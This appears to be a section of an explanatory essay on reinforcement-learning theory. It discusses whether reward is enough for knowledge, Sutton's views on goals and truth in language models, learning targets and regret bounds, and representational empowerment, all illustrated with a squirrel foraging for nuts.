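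Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback can be seen as one overall reward, which the system maximises by constructing other rewards. Each constructed reward is a specialised problem formulation in Glukhov's broad sense, but the system produces it to maximise the overall one, so this design would answer his objection if it worked. There would still be a gap between the reward and the intended task, since a user can be satisfied with bad advice. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, warns that an adaptable reward could make a bad objective worse as well as correct it.

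The post also objects that people learn a great deal from one another through language, not only from reward. Silver and Sutton count contact with people as experience. But an agent that is told there is a nut under the oak can gain true information before it receives any reward. Reward therefore need not be the source of everything an agent learns, even if it is the reason the agent listens.

### Is there any truth without a goal?

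Sutton went further in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, arguing that large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, cannot have prior knowledge. He said that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that a system without a goal has no truth to guess at because nothing makes it right to say one thing rather than another. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward.

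This argument, which implies that truth depends on reward as much as relevance does, mistakenly treats right actions and true information as the same thing. What a squirrel wants affects whether it should dig under the oak, but not whether there is a nut there. Sutton accepted something close to this distinction in the same interview, where he called a model of the world "an even simpler case", since an agent can predict what will happen and then see whether it does. That check requires an environment but no reward, as with general value functions.

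Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token, or piece of text. Sutton answered that this isn't a real goal, because predicting the text does not change it. He added that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. Patel later argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes that last one token.

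They can disagree about what counts as a goal and still agree on whether predictions can be true. During training, a model's prediction of the next word is checked against what someone wrote, not against the world. If 70% of the stories about a wood put the nut under the oak and it is really under the beech, the best prediction of the next story gives "oak" a probability of 70%, which matches the stories but is misleading about where the nut is. Predicting text can still lead a network to store accurate information about the world, as the taxi routes did with the map of Manhattan.

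Silver and colleagues gave a better reason in 2021 to think that prediction is not enough. Prediction provides no principle for choosing actions, so it cannot produce goal-directed intelligence by itself. But this argument is about intelligence, and an agent could have knowledge without acting on it well. Their hypothesis is also only that reward is *enough*, so it could be true even if agents can acquire knowledge without reward.

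Sutton still regards goals as essential. He called having a goal "a central part of the mind" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But the knowledge he described in his May 2026 lecture consists of beliefs about ways of behaving, which can be true or false whatever the agent's goal is.

An agent's goals may include knowledge itself. Sutton told AIhub that people value understanding the world separately from getting food and drink. If a squirrel got reward for satisfying its curiosity, the number of mushrooms could become relevant to its reward. But if satisfying any kind of curiosity counted as reward, the reward-is-enough hypothesis would be nearly empty, because any knowledge an agent acquired could be said to bring it reward.

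### Choosing a learning target

Indiscriminate curiosity is also a poor way to learn. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, cite an experiment in which a "noisy TV" showing complex but irrelevant patterns distracted a curious agent from useful information. They propose that a designer decide explicitly what an agent should learn. The *environment proxy* is what the agent tries to retain information about, such as a simplified model of its surroundings. The *learning target* is what it actively tries to find out. A good target requires few bits of information about the environment and allows the agent to act with little regret.

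Suppose eight trees each drop a fixed number of nuts every day. Each tree's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15, and a squirrel can visit one tree a day. The table shows how well it could do once it had learned each target:

| Learning target | Bits needed | Average nuts a day | Regret a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tree's number | 32 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Which of the eight trees is best | at most 3 | 13.7 | 0 |
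| Which of the first two trees is better | at most 1 | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 7.5 | 6.2 |

The squirrel may have to count nuts to find the best tree, but it doesn't need to learn every tree's exact number.

Learning also costs reward, because the squirrel has to visit bad trees to find out that they are bad. Lu and colleagues proved that, as long as the agent doesn't lose information about its target, its total regret is at most

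√(I(χ; E) × ΣΓ) + regret from acting on the target

Here χ is the target, E is the environment, and I(χ; E) is the number of bits the target requires. Γ is the square of the reward the agent gives up at a step, divided by the bits it gains about the target, and Σ adds this up over all the steps. If Γ is 400 every day, the limit on nuts lost while learning the best tree is √(3 × 4,000) ≈ 110 over 10 days and √(3 × 40,000) ≈ 346 over 100 days. A squirrel that learned nothing would lose about 62 nuts over 10 days and 620 over 100. On these figures, learning is worthwhile over 100 days but may not be over 10.

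This method makes the task's role explicit because it measures regret by reward. Lu and colleagues say that proxies and targets "reflect a designer's intent", which supports Glukhov's view that much depends on designers' choices. But the designer judges every possible target by the same reward, so the target is a means of getting that reward rather than an alternative to it.

### Judging knowledge by how an agent can change it

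Zhou and colleagues try to move the standard inside the agent. They propose *representational empowerment*, which measures how many different ways an agent could reliably modify its own store of knowledge. They expect this to prepare it for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. For a store Z, a modified store Z′ and a sequence of modifications ω, the measure is the highest possible value of

I(Z′; ω | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)

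The first term on the right measures the variety of stores the agent could produce. The second measures how uncertain the agent would be about the result of a given modification.

Their example is an agent that learns to play melodies using a library of small programs. They estimate the empowerment of three libraries:

- One with separate programs for moving up and down in pitch can produce about 6 usefully different libraries, which gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.59 bits.
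- One with a general program for moving in either direction and another for repeating a pattern can produce about 18, or 4.17 bits.
- One that replaces the general program with a powerful neural network can produce about 21, or 4.39 bits. But many changes to the network have unpredictable results, which takes off 0.75 bits and leaves 3.64.

The agent should therefore keep the second library. These are illustrative estimates, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether such an agent learns new tasks faster.

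The formula contains no reward, but tasks still affect the result. A new program is considered for the library only after it has proved useful in a task. Someone also has to choose the possible modifications and decide when two libraries count as different. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn a "task-relevant notion of similarity" for this.

The formula has no term for truth either. A squirrel with a false map of its wood could rearrange that map in as many ways as a squirrel with a true one, and would get the same score. Representational empowerment might help an agent decide which information to keep when it doesn't know what tasks it will face, but it cannot determine which of that information is knowledge.
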